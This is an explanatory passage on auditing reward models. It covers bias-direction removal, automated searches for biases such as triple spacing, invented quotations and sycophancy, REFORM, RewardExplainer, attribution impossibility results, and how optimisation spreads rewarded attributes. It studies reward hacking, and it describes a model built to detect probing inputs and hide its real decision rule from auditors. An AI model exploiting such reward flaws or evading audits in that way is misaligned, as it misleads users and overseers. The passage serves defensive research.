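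Removing the length, hedging and order directions, one at a time or all together, left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 within a point of its original 70.1%. The paper's formal test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is generous because only about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark. Removing the length direction also gave mostly favourable results in a best-of-N test.

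The same method failed for sycophancy. For Skywork Qwen 8B on one collection of reasoning tasks, removing agreement cut the rate at which the reward model agreed with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the reward model got wrong by itself, its agreement with users who had the right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the Ai2 model became worse on both measures. In a further experiment, a simple classifier using the reward models' internal representations could often barely distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which suggests that the method fails because it removes both kinds of agreement together.

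The researchers also tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that sounds like a particular language model. They measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 responses, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Unlike the other tests, this one compares existing responses, so differences in quality could explain some of the result. For instance, Skywork Llama's lowest correlations were with two Llama 2 models, which are older and may write worse answers. Separating style from quality would require a rewriter that could put the same content into another model's style.

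## Searching for attributes nobody listed

A fixed list of tests covers only the attributes somebody thought to include. *One Bias After Another* found that answer order and the style of particular language models can affect scores, but only because its researchers chose to test for them. An auditor with a list of well-known biases would have had no reason to test for the goblins and gremlins that spread through OpenAI's models. A search instead starts from the scores and looks for attributes that might explain them.

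Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated such a search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. Their method uses a language model to propose attributes, tests them with counterfactual pairs, and bases new proposals on the most promising ones. Like Jiang and colleagues' method, it needs only the reward model's scores.

### A bias as a disagreement

For each candidate attribute, the researchers measure two things. One is the attribute effect, written R(A) for attribute A. The other is the judge win rate, J(A), which is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. An attribute is a bias if

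R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

The reward model must score responses with the attribute higher on average, while the judge must usually prefer the response without it. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge instead of people because a search tests hundreds of attributes per topic.

This definition leaves out some spurious attributes. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9 but made no difference to the judge's preference, with a win rate of 0.50. So it doesn't count as a bias, but a generator could still learn to end every answer that way. An auditor who wants to catch useless habits as well as harmful ones should also keep attributes with a judge win rate near 0.5.

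### How the search proceeds

The researchers wrote 20 topic descriptions, such as Python debugging, workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models turn each into a set of user prompts. They searched each topic separately because effects can differ between topics. In a broad mixture of 512 prompts, for example, list formatting had an effect of 0.02 on the reward model they studied, but for requests for how-to guides the effect was 2.30.

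Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, respond to the prompts, and the reward model scores the responses. Another language model then receives several responses to the same prompt, in order of score, and proposes attributes that might explain the order. Its instructions don't mention reward models, since that might lead it to repeat biases described in its training data. The scores it receives are also reversed, so the responses that the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst, and its task is to identify what the low-scoring responses have in common. This encourages it to look for faults. Merging near-duplicates leaves up to 64 candidates.

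GPT-5 mini then adds each attribute to responses from a small batch of prompts (16 in the first round and 32 in later ones), changing as little else as possible. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, removing those with the lowest effects on the reward model's score. It then shows the remaining pairs to the judge, which is the expensive step, and drops up to 30% of the candidates, removing those with the highest judge win rates.

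Of the remaining candidates, the search keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate has both a larger effect and a lower judge win rate. For example, a candidate with an effect of 2.0 and a win rate of 0.4 can share the frontier with one that has an effect of 1.0 and a win rate of 0.1. A third candidate with an effect of 0.8 and a win rate of 0.3 is not on it, because the second has a larger effect and a lower win rate.

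A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and these compete with their parents in the next round. After five rounds, the search has tried 320 candidates for the topic and keeps 10.

The validation step tests those 10 candidates on new prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Using models from different companies should make the off-target changes less similar than if one model did all the rewriting. A candidate passes if the pooled results show that it raises the score and lowers the judge's preference for the response, with both effects significant after a Bonferroni correction. Usually zero to five pass per topic. The researchers then removed duplicates by hand, along with any attributes they did not think people would find undesirable.

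### Results on a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The final test, on unseen prompts, required each half of the definition to hold with at least two of the three rewriters. To check this, they doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values, multiplied the result by 17 to correct for the number of candidates, and required a value below 0.01. Ten candidates passed. The ranges in the table span the lowest to highest results among the three rewriters.

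| Topic | Attribute | Effect on score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that claims objectivity "as an AI" | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36% to 41% |
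| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9% to 36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11% to 55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12% to 33% |
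| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

Several rewriters are needed because a search that selects large effects from one rewriter will also select that rewriter's off-target changes. Four candidates failed because their effect on the reward model was unreliable, and all four had their largest effect with GPT-5 mini, the only rewriter used during the search. The most extreme case was writing TikTok ideas as long paragraphs, which had an effect of 6.37 with GPT-5 mini but only 0.27 with Claude Haiku and 0.99 with Grok.

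Two of the ten successes are also doubtful. The researchers applied the two-out-of-three rule separately to the reward model and the judge, so a different pair of rewriters could satisfy the rule for each. Encouragement to gather evidence raised the reward model's score when GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku added it, while the judge disliked it when GPT-5 mini or Grok added it. Only GPT-5 mini's edits showed the disagreement that defines a bias. The same is true of describing mistakes that get people caught. The other eight attributes showed the disagreement with at least two rewriters.

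Several of the edits also add content to very short refusals. In one printed pair, "I can't fulfill that request" gains a sentence about how people get caught, which takes the response from 5 words to 29. Skywork-V2-8B may score a refusal with almost any second sentence above a bare one. The auditor could test this by adding a harmless sentence of the same length instead and comparing the change in score. The paper's quality check doesn't rule this out. GPT-5 mini gave at least 95% of each rewriter's sampled edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target attribute, but some of the edits it graded were its own.

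### Triple spaces

The most surprising result doesn't have this problem, because the only change is wider spacing between the words. With an effect of about 1.2, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people would choose the triple-spaced version 77% of the time, but the judge chose it 2% of the time.

None of the sampled responses had triple spaces. One of them contained a typing error, and the search reached triple spaces from there in three steps:

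| Step | Candidate | Effect on score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two candidates, but the judge disliked them so strongly that they survived long enough to produce the third. A stricter search that dropped every attribute with a negative effect would have ended this line at the start. (The effects in these steps come from small batches, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise.)

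When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive in 11 topics, clearly negative in 7 and close to zero in 2. The average over all 20 is only about 0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics equally would probably have found no effect. They do not know why the reward model behaves this way, and they note that a generator may never learn to use triple spaces because its normal writing is so different.

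### Invented details

Prompts in another topic asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a secret update to a video game. For these prompts, the search found that the reward model scored responses higher when they contained a made-up quotation. In one example, the words "as FromSoftware stated 'No crossplay changes.'" were added to a response that said it could not verify the update.

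The researchers suspected that quotations were part of a broader problem. They wrote an attribute by hand to cover it, "specific hallucinated details and subtly false information", and tested it with instructions to keep the length, tone and any refusal the same. Its effect was 2.52, about twice the effect of the quotation, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. The researchers speculate that reward models like this one may help explain why RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

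The attribute a search identifies can therefore be too narrow. A developer who penalised only unsourced quotations would leave most of this fault uncorrected, so someone has to read the pairs and look for what else they have in common.

### When the judge shares the fault

The search can only find attributes on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour flattery, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards that attribute. This is a realistic risk, since the three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried as judges chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that biases were common both in judges that write out a verdict and in judges that output a score. *BiasScope* (2026) ran an automated search for unlisted biases in judges and used it to build a harder test set, on which even powerful language models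 were wrong more than half the time.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print random pairs so that readers can check. The triple-spaced texts are plainly worse, but it is less obvious that people would object to a response that tells a chemtrail believer to consider professional support "if this is causing you distress". The manual check at the end can remove an attribute that only the judge dislikes, but it can't bring back one that the judge wrongly approved.

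Human preferences can replace the judge at the start of a search. He and colleagues took 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a proposed explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with a clear human preference on that pair and edits in both directions moved the score as predicted. This avoids the judge's blind spots, but a person's choice between two whole responses doesn't show what they thought of any one attribute.

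A search can also use preference data alone, without a reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for features that separate preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench 2, and found familiar ones such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals. This method shows which shortcuts a reward model could learn from a set of comparisons, but not whether a particular model has learned them.

### How much the search misses

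To measure recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, the auditor needs biases that are known to be present. Wang and colleagues planted three: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They made two versions of one reward model, adding a fixed bonus for the attribute in the first and subtracting the same amount in the second, which served as the judge. They added random noise to both to represent everything else that affects a score. Then they checked whether the proposal step named the planted attribute.

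The language model often proposed the planted attribute, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers infer that it doesn't strictly propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may partly be listing whatever stands out in the text, which would make the result less impressive. How common the attribute was mattered much more than the noise, and the proposal step did best when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. All three planted attributes are also standard features of chatbot writing, and none was as odd as triple spacing.

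An attribute that never appears in the samples can't be proposed directly. If 1% of responses have it, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. Variation can sometimes make up for this, as it did with triple spaces, but only if a similar attribute appears in the samples. This is another reason to sample heavily from the reference generator, whose responses may differ from those of the six open models used here.

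The researchers also compared deep searches with a flat one, giving each 320 candidates per topic. The deep searches ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, or three rounds with eight. The flat search proposed all its candidates at the start and tested them once. The researchers scored each search by adding up the effects of its surviving attributes, discounting each by its similarity to a stronger one. If two attributes have effects of 2.0 and 1.0 and a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.0 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.2.

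Five rounds did best, three came second and the flat search came last. But this is weak evidence, because each configuration ran only once and only 6 of the 20 topics produced any survivors. The way the search found triple spacing makes the result plausible, since later proposals built on earlier test results, which a flat search doesn't have.

### Searching for failures instead

Pathmanathan and Huang's REFORM (*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) searches for individual responses that the reward model misjudges, without naming any attribute. To find them, it uses the reward model to steer a language model's text generation.

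To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model trained to write the kind of response people prefer. At each step it takes the five likeliest next tokens and picks the one that minimises

r(x, text so far + token) − α · log π(token),

where π(token) is the probability that the language model gives the token and α controls how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens unless α were negative.) The language model should keep the response good while the choice of tokens pushes the score down. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that push the score up. Both versions score unfinished text, which reward models are not designed for, but earlier work found that this works tolerably well.

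REFORM then repairs the reward model. It takes the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model already fits best, which earlier research suggests have the most influence, and generates a good and a bad variant for each. It adds the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking to the training data with the correct labels, and the developer trains a new reward model from scratch.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and two sets of safety comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU BeaverTails. REFORM found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores, though it missed some of the bad ones. Earlier methods, including the attribute prompts of Jiang and colleagues, were about as good at finding the bad responses but did poorly at finding the good ones. REFORM found more of the bad responses when allowed ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became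 less readable.

Padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words also disrupted the retrained reward models less, although capital letters were an exception. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% in the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which also covers a 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each, the drops amount to three and nine pairs, which chance could easily explain. Training from scratch was essential, since fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples cut its BeaverTails accuracy to 51.51%, close to guessing.

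Gemini rated the outputs of generators optimised against the repaired reward models as about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. This held for best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement learning and training directly on comparisons the reward model had labelled.

A failure found this way is a complete text that a person can check and a developer can train on. It may also expose a fault that no language model would propose. But a single text doesn't show which attribute caused the failure. In one printed example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The response labelled as preferred gives advice and scores 3.28, while REFORM's variant refuses, in mangled spelling and random capitals, and scores −1.21. The reward model could be penalising the refusal, the spelling or the capitals.

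An auditor can answer that question with a named attribute by adding it to hundreds of other responses, measuring its effect, comparing the result with human judgements and later counting how often the generator shows it. The two methods could also be combined. Pathmanathan and Huang say that explaining the failures they found would take a further analysis of attributes, which the proposal step of Wang and colleagues could supply. REFORM's responses could in turn provide that step with examples of attributes that ordinary samples lack.

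## When an attribute-level explanation can be trusted

"This reward model rewards direct answers" is a causal claim that making a response more direct, while changing nothing else, would raise its score, at least on the kind of prompt in question. Language models can write hundreds of these explanations, and most sound plausible. An auditor can test one by making edits that strengthen and weaken the attribute, changing the rewriter, changing the prompts, and checking whether the attribute is named correctly.

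### Four ways to test an explanation

If the explanation is right, adding the attribute should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. He et al. give an example in which a user asks to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the answer is −1. One response works through several steps, arrives at 24 and scores 4.81. Another gives only the answer 4 and scores 2.39. Adding step-by-step working to the short response raised its score by 1.31, and removing it from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. Since both answers are wrong, the reward model seems to reward the working itself, unless the rewriter also corrected the algebra.

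If adding the steps had raised the score but removing them had not lowered it, the long response might have had other features, such as a closing summary, that kept its score up. The rewriter might also have polished the text during both edits. If neither edit had changed the score as expected, the steps probably just happened to appear in the higher-scoring response.

The result should also hold with a different rewriter. Suppose one rewriter makes a response "warmer" by adding a sentence of sympathy, while another adds exclamation marks. If only the sympathy raises the score, "rewards warmth" is too broad an explanation. An effect that appears with only one rewriter may also come from unintended changes that rewriter made to other attributes, which is why Wang and colleagues used three rewriters.

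Testing an explanation on other prompts can show that it needs a condition. He et al. combined explanations of 100 response pairs into 15 general preferences of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One preference is for plain answers with little digression, and another is for answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Both can be true, but probably not for the same prompts. The effect of triple spacing even changed sign between topics, so when an explanation fails on new prompts, the auditor may need to narrow it rather than discard it.

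Finally, the score may change because of something that accompanies the named attribute. In another example from He and colleagues, a user asks why cattle can fly. The response is muddled, saying both that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" and that they can't naturally fly. To test whether the reward model favours answering before giving context, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the new sentence also supplied a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked.

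The removal edit is a better test because it started with a correct response and moved the answer from the beginning to the end. This lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75, so directness seems to matter. But the drop is less than half the size of the earlier rise, so much of that rise may have come from the correct answer. An auditor could check by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the end of the muddled response. If the score rose by about as much as before, correctness would explain the rise better than directness. A developer who mistakenly attributed the rise to directness might try to train away that preference and weaken the preference for correct answers instead.

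### Training a model to explain a reward model

Testing every explanation with new edits is slow. He and colleagues therefore used the results of such edits to train a small language model, RewardExplainer, in two stages. The model can explain a new pair of responses without any editing.

In the first, GPT-4o wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses that the reward model had scored, and the explainer learned to imitate them. These explanations were plausible, but nobody had tested them against the reward model.

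In the second stage, the explainer proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 response pairs. GPT-5.4 mini looked for short phrases in the two responses that showed the named behaviour, and the researchers dropped any explanation that did not distinguish the responses. GPT-5.4 mini then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, working around those phrases. Explanations that passed in both directions went into a "chosen" list for the pair, and an equal number of the others went into a "rejected" list.

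The explainer then learned from these lists through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With M⁺ for the chosen list, M⁻ for the rejected list, π for the explainer in training and π₀ for the explainer at the start of this stage, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(M⁺) / π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻) / π₀(M⁻))]).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of a list's new probability to its old one. He et al. set β to 0.1. If the chosen list becomes twice as likely and the rejected list half as likely, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

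In this test, the explainer, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), gave three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the percentage of explanations for which adding the behaviour raised the score, the percentage for which removing it lowered the score, and the percentage for which both edits worked.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX (add / remove / both) | Skywork 1.7B (add / remove / both) | RM-Mistral-7B (add / remove / both) |
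|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' fixed attributes | 27.4 / 28.3 / 21.1 | 29.7 / 28.5 / 23.1 | 24.9 / 25.7 / 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 / 43.5 / 35.6 | 49.8 / 44.3 / 35.0 | 48.8 / 46.9 / 38.1 |
| Explainer after imitation | 45.0 / 42.5 / 32.3 | 39.8 / 35.0 / 27.1 | 48.5 / 46.5 / 38.0 |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.3 / 58.6 / 48.4 | 59.4 / 51.7 / 41.4 | 55.8 / 53.3 / 42.9 |

Training the explainer on the reward model's reactions helped. On RM-Mistral-7B, the trained explainer passed both tests more often than GPT-4o, by an average of 6.3 percentage points across three training runs, and the difference was statistically significant in each run. Its explanations were also more informative. GPT-5 mini was given only an explanation and had to guess which response FsfairX had scored higher. It was right 91.6% of the time with the trained explainer's explanations and 74.6% with GPT-4o's.

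Even so, more than half of the explanations failed in at least one direction for every reward model and every explainer that He and colleagues tried. An explanation from RewardExplainer is therefore worth testing, but an auditor can't take it as established.

Both tests are also easy to pass, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both. He and colleagues made untargeted edits only to compare editing quality, so they do not report how often an arbitrary edit passes.

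The fixed attributes scored below a quarter, perhaps because an explanation counts as a failure when the rewriter can't make the edit. The instructions for adding a behaviour forbid new facts and corrections, which makes it nearly impossible to add attributes such as "informativeness" and "correctness" from Jiang and colleagues' list. Some of RewardExplainer's large lead over the fixed attributes may come from this rule.

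Counting only the direction of a score change can also hide a misnamed attribute. In another pair of responses, to a question about how many legs a MacBook has, the lower-scoring one says four and the higher-scoring one says that a laptop has no legs. One proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that describe the object's physical structure. Adding such a description to the wrong answer raised its score by 5.73, while removing it from the right answer lowered the score by only 0.69. Both edits count as successes, but it's hard to describe a laptop's structure without revealing that it has no legs, so much of the larger change may come from correcting the mistake.

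### From explanations to repairs

He and colleagues also used the explanations to retrain the reward models. They selected explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, then had GPT-5.5 merge these into a short list for each reward model. For RM-Mistral-7B, the list contained padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

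For each attribute, the researchers took 500 human comparisons and had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected response. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred response was still better and that only the rejected one had the attribute. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs passed these checks and a length limit, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six attributes would give. The researchers fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary comparisons. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total amount of ordinary data.

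| Benchmark and reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RewardHackBench, Skywork 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| JudgeBiasBench, FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| JudgeBiasBench, RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| JudgeBiasBench, Skywork 1.7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

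The control, which used ordinary data alone, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs made a larger difference for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but almost none for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX but fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 points for Skywork.

The attribute "quantified uncertainty" shows how a loose name could cause trouble in a repair. In the illustration, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is 70%, with a variation of about two points between runs, and asks what to expect. The original response says "around 70%". The edited version claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to that estimate, a figure with no basis in the prompt. But a good answer would mention the two-point variation, which is also quantified uncertainty, so a reward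 model trained against this attribute could learn to penalise the variation the user gave as well as the invented figure.

### When language models write and grade the edits

Most steps in these experiments used language models from one company. GPT-4o wrote the first explanations, made the repair edits and checked them. GPT-5.4 mini made the training edits, and GPT-5 mini made the evaluation edits and judged the quality of the explanations. Using different rewriters for training and evaluation is useful, but two related models may well share habits such as tidying up grammar.

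The judge doesn't affect the add and remove results, because those come from the reward model's own scores. Those scores don't show whether each edit changed only what its label describes. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-5 mini rated the additions 9.6 out of 10 on average and the removals 9.3. GPT-4.1 mini, which had not made the edits, gave nearly the same ratings.

Yet all three additions that He and colleagues print from this sample have off-target changes. Besides the cattle example, an edit meant to mention the source of an answer also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems". An edit meant to add a clarifying question about waves replaced an irrelevant question about the moon, so the score may have risen because the irrelevant question was removed. So two language models can rate an edit highly even when it contains off-target changes that a person can spot in a few seconds.

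Training the explainer on these tests carries a further risk. If the rewriter tends to improve responses when it adds certain attributes, DPO teaches the explainer to name those attributes because they pass the tests. The explainer would then have learned what the rewriter does well as much as what the reward model rewards. An auditor could check for this with little effort by showing human readers pairs of original and edited responses without the label and asking what changed. If most readers of the cattle pair wrote "it now gives the right answer", the label would be wrong.

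### Why some attribution methods can do no better than guessing

Researchers have studied similar questions for longer in feature attribution, which assigns each input of a model a share of the credit for its output. The best-known negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method with two properties:

- The method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over some baseline inputs X.
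- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the attribution of a feature depends only on that feature's own function.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's local slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose two reward models depend only on length, and both give 1 point to a 100-word response and 3 points to a 300-word response. With the 100-word response as the baseline, any complete attribution method must give length an attribution of 2 for both models. But the first model's score might still be rising at 300 words, while the second's might have peaked at 250 words and be falling. Padding the 300-word response would then raise its score under the first model and lower it under the second, even though the attributions are the same.

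The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model has near some input, such as a rising or a falling score. Sensitivity is the rate at which the user detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which the user correctly rules it out. In the worst case over possible models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

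which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. This requires a flexible class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy, and baseline inputs outside the region of interest. It does not apply to a purely linear model, where the attributions are informative.

A worst-case theorem may not describe how trained models behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but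 not on images. The networks were small and none was a reward model, so the error rates may not carry over to reward models.

The theorem does not apply to a direct perturbation test, because the auditor doesn't infer the effect of an edit from an attribution. In the length example, the auditor would pad the 300-word response and score it, which immediately distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues in fact recommend this kind of repeated evaluation. For one feature, they show that n random changes can detect a sensitive model with probability of at least

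1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 evaluations give a 90% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Their example with ten features needs about 20,000 evaluations.

The problem does affect an auditor who turns the test results into Shapley values and uses them to predict the effect of another edit. The theorem assumes features with a range of values, so it does not strictly cover attributes that are either present or absent. But the earlier example of two reward models with identical Shapley values shows the same problem. The auditor should therefore keep the original score changes, though these are also limited, since the effect of padding a response by 50 words doesn't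 establish the effect of adding another 300.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. They then applied six popular methods to a classifier of news articles and compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in the same position in both rankings. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

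Attribution methods can disagree without most of them being wrong. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods measure an effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same output, baseline, path from baseline to input, and distribution of perturbed inputs. Otherwise they compute different quantities, so their results need not match.

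Two perturbation tests can disagree because they measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how length affects the scores of answers to short chat questions. An audit that padded mathematical solutions could find the opposite effect without contradicting them. Before treating two audits as contradictory, the auditor should check that they used the same reward model, prompts, definition of the attribute and direction of editing. If only the rewriter differs, the disagreement is evidence that at least one rewriter is changing something besides the attribute.

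### Edits unlike anything a generator would write

Perturbation tests share a weakness with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. All three rely on artificial inputs, which a model may treat differently from the inputs it receives in use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier that used only race to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, then added a detector for artificial inputs so that the system used race on real cases and an irrelevant feature on anything that looked altered. They reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP no longer identified race as important, although every decision about a real defendant still depended on it.

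A reward model could mislead an auditor in the same way without anyone intending it. Reward models learn from ordinary responses written by people or language models. An edited response may combine features that rarely occur together, such as a confident tone with a leftover list of caveats, so its score is an extrapolation to unfamiliar text. *RATE*'s double rewrite does not solve this because it compares two rewritten texts. If an attribute raised scores in ordinary responses but had no effect in rewritten ones, the estimated effect would be zero.

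*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model encountered in training. Changes to a model's internal concepts must therefore stay within the range of values already observed. An auditor can apply the same rule to text. If the reference generator's answers run from 80 to 500 words, a test that pads them to 2,000 words measures behaviour at a length that ordinary training data may barely cover.

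As Slack and colleagues' detector suggests, the auditor can also train a classifier to distinguish edited responses from untouched ones and test it on new examples. If the classifier easily tells them apart, the edits leave traces that could also affect the reward model's scores. Another check is to compute each edited response's probability under the reference generator and see whether the attribute effect changes when the least probable edits are excluded.

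The auditor can also look for pairs of unedited responses from the generator where only one happens to show the attribute. These pairs differ in other ways too, so they can't replace the edited pairs, but an effect that appears only in the edited pairs is suspect. It may still be real. The triple-spaced responses were very unlike normal writing, and the reward model scored many of them higher, so an auditor should report improbable edits separately instead of deleting them.

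## How optimisation turns attribute effects into behaviour

An attribute effect describes a reward model's scores, but a developer wants to know how the generator will behave after training or selection has raised those scores. When the penalised objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, an exact formula gives the best possible generator. The formula shows that how much an attribute spreads depends on the attribute effect and on two things that counterfactual pairs don't measure: what else tends to accompany the attribute in the generator's own responses, and how often the generator shows it before optimisation.

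### The formula for the optimised generator

Take one prompt x. Multiply the reference generator's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With this definition, the objective for any generator π equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximises the objective. Raising a response's score by one point multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a constant C(x) to every score multiplies Z(x) and each response's unnormalised probability by the same factor, so π* doesn't change.

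Now let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. (It can also be a quantity such as length.) The average of g is the attribute's prevalence, and the change in that average is the drift. Differentiating the average with respect to 1/β gives

d E[g] / d(1/β) = E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r] = Cov(g, r),

where the averages run over the responses of the generator that is optimal at the current β. As the developer weakens the penalty, the attribute spreads for as long as it has a positive covariance with the score. For an attribute that is either present or absent, with prevalence p,

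Cov(g, r) = p(1 − p) × (mean score with the attribute − mean score without it).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses have the attribute and close to zero when almost all or almost none do.

### Why the covariance differs from the attribute effect

The difference in mean scores is the same group comparison as before, applied to one generator's responses to one prompt. It is a poor estimate of how an edit would change the score. But it is the right quantity for the first stage of optimisation, because optimisation makes whole responses more likely, with all their attributes, rather than editing them.

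In an earlier example, a reward model gave 2 points to correct answers and ignored length, but 80% of the long answers were correct and only 30% of the short ones. Suppose half of the reference generator's answers to some prompt are long. The attribute effect of length is zero, yet long answers score one point higher on average, so optimisation starts to make them more common. At β = 1 they make up 68% of the answers. However small β becomes, they never exceed 73%, because by then nearly every answer is correct and long answers no longer score higher on average. A reward model that gave one point for length and ignored correctness would increase the share of long answers at the same rate at first, but the share would keep rising until almost every answer was long.

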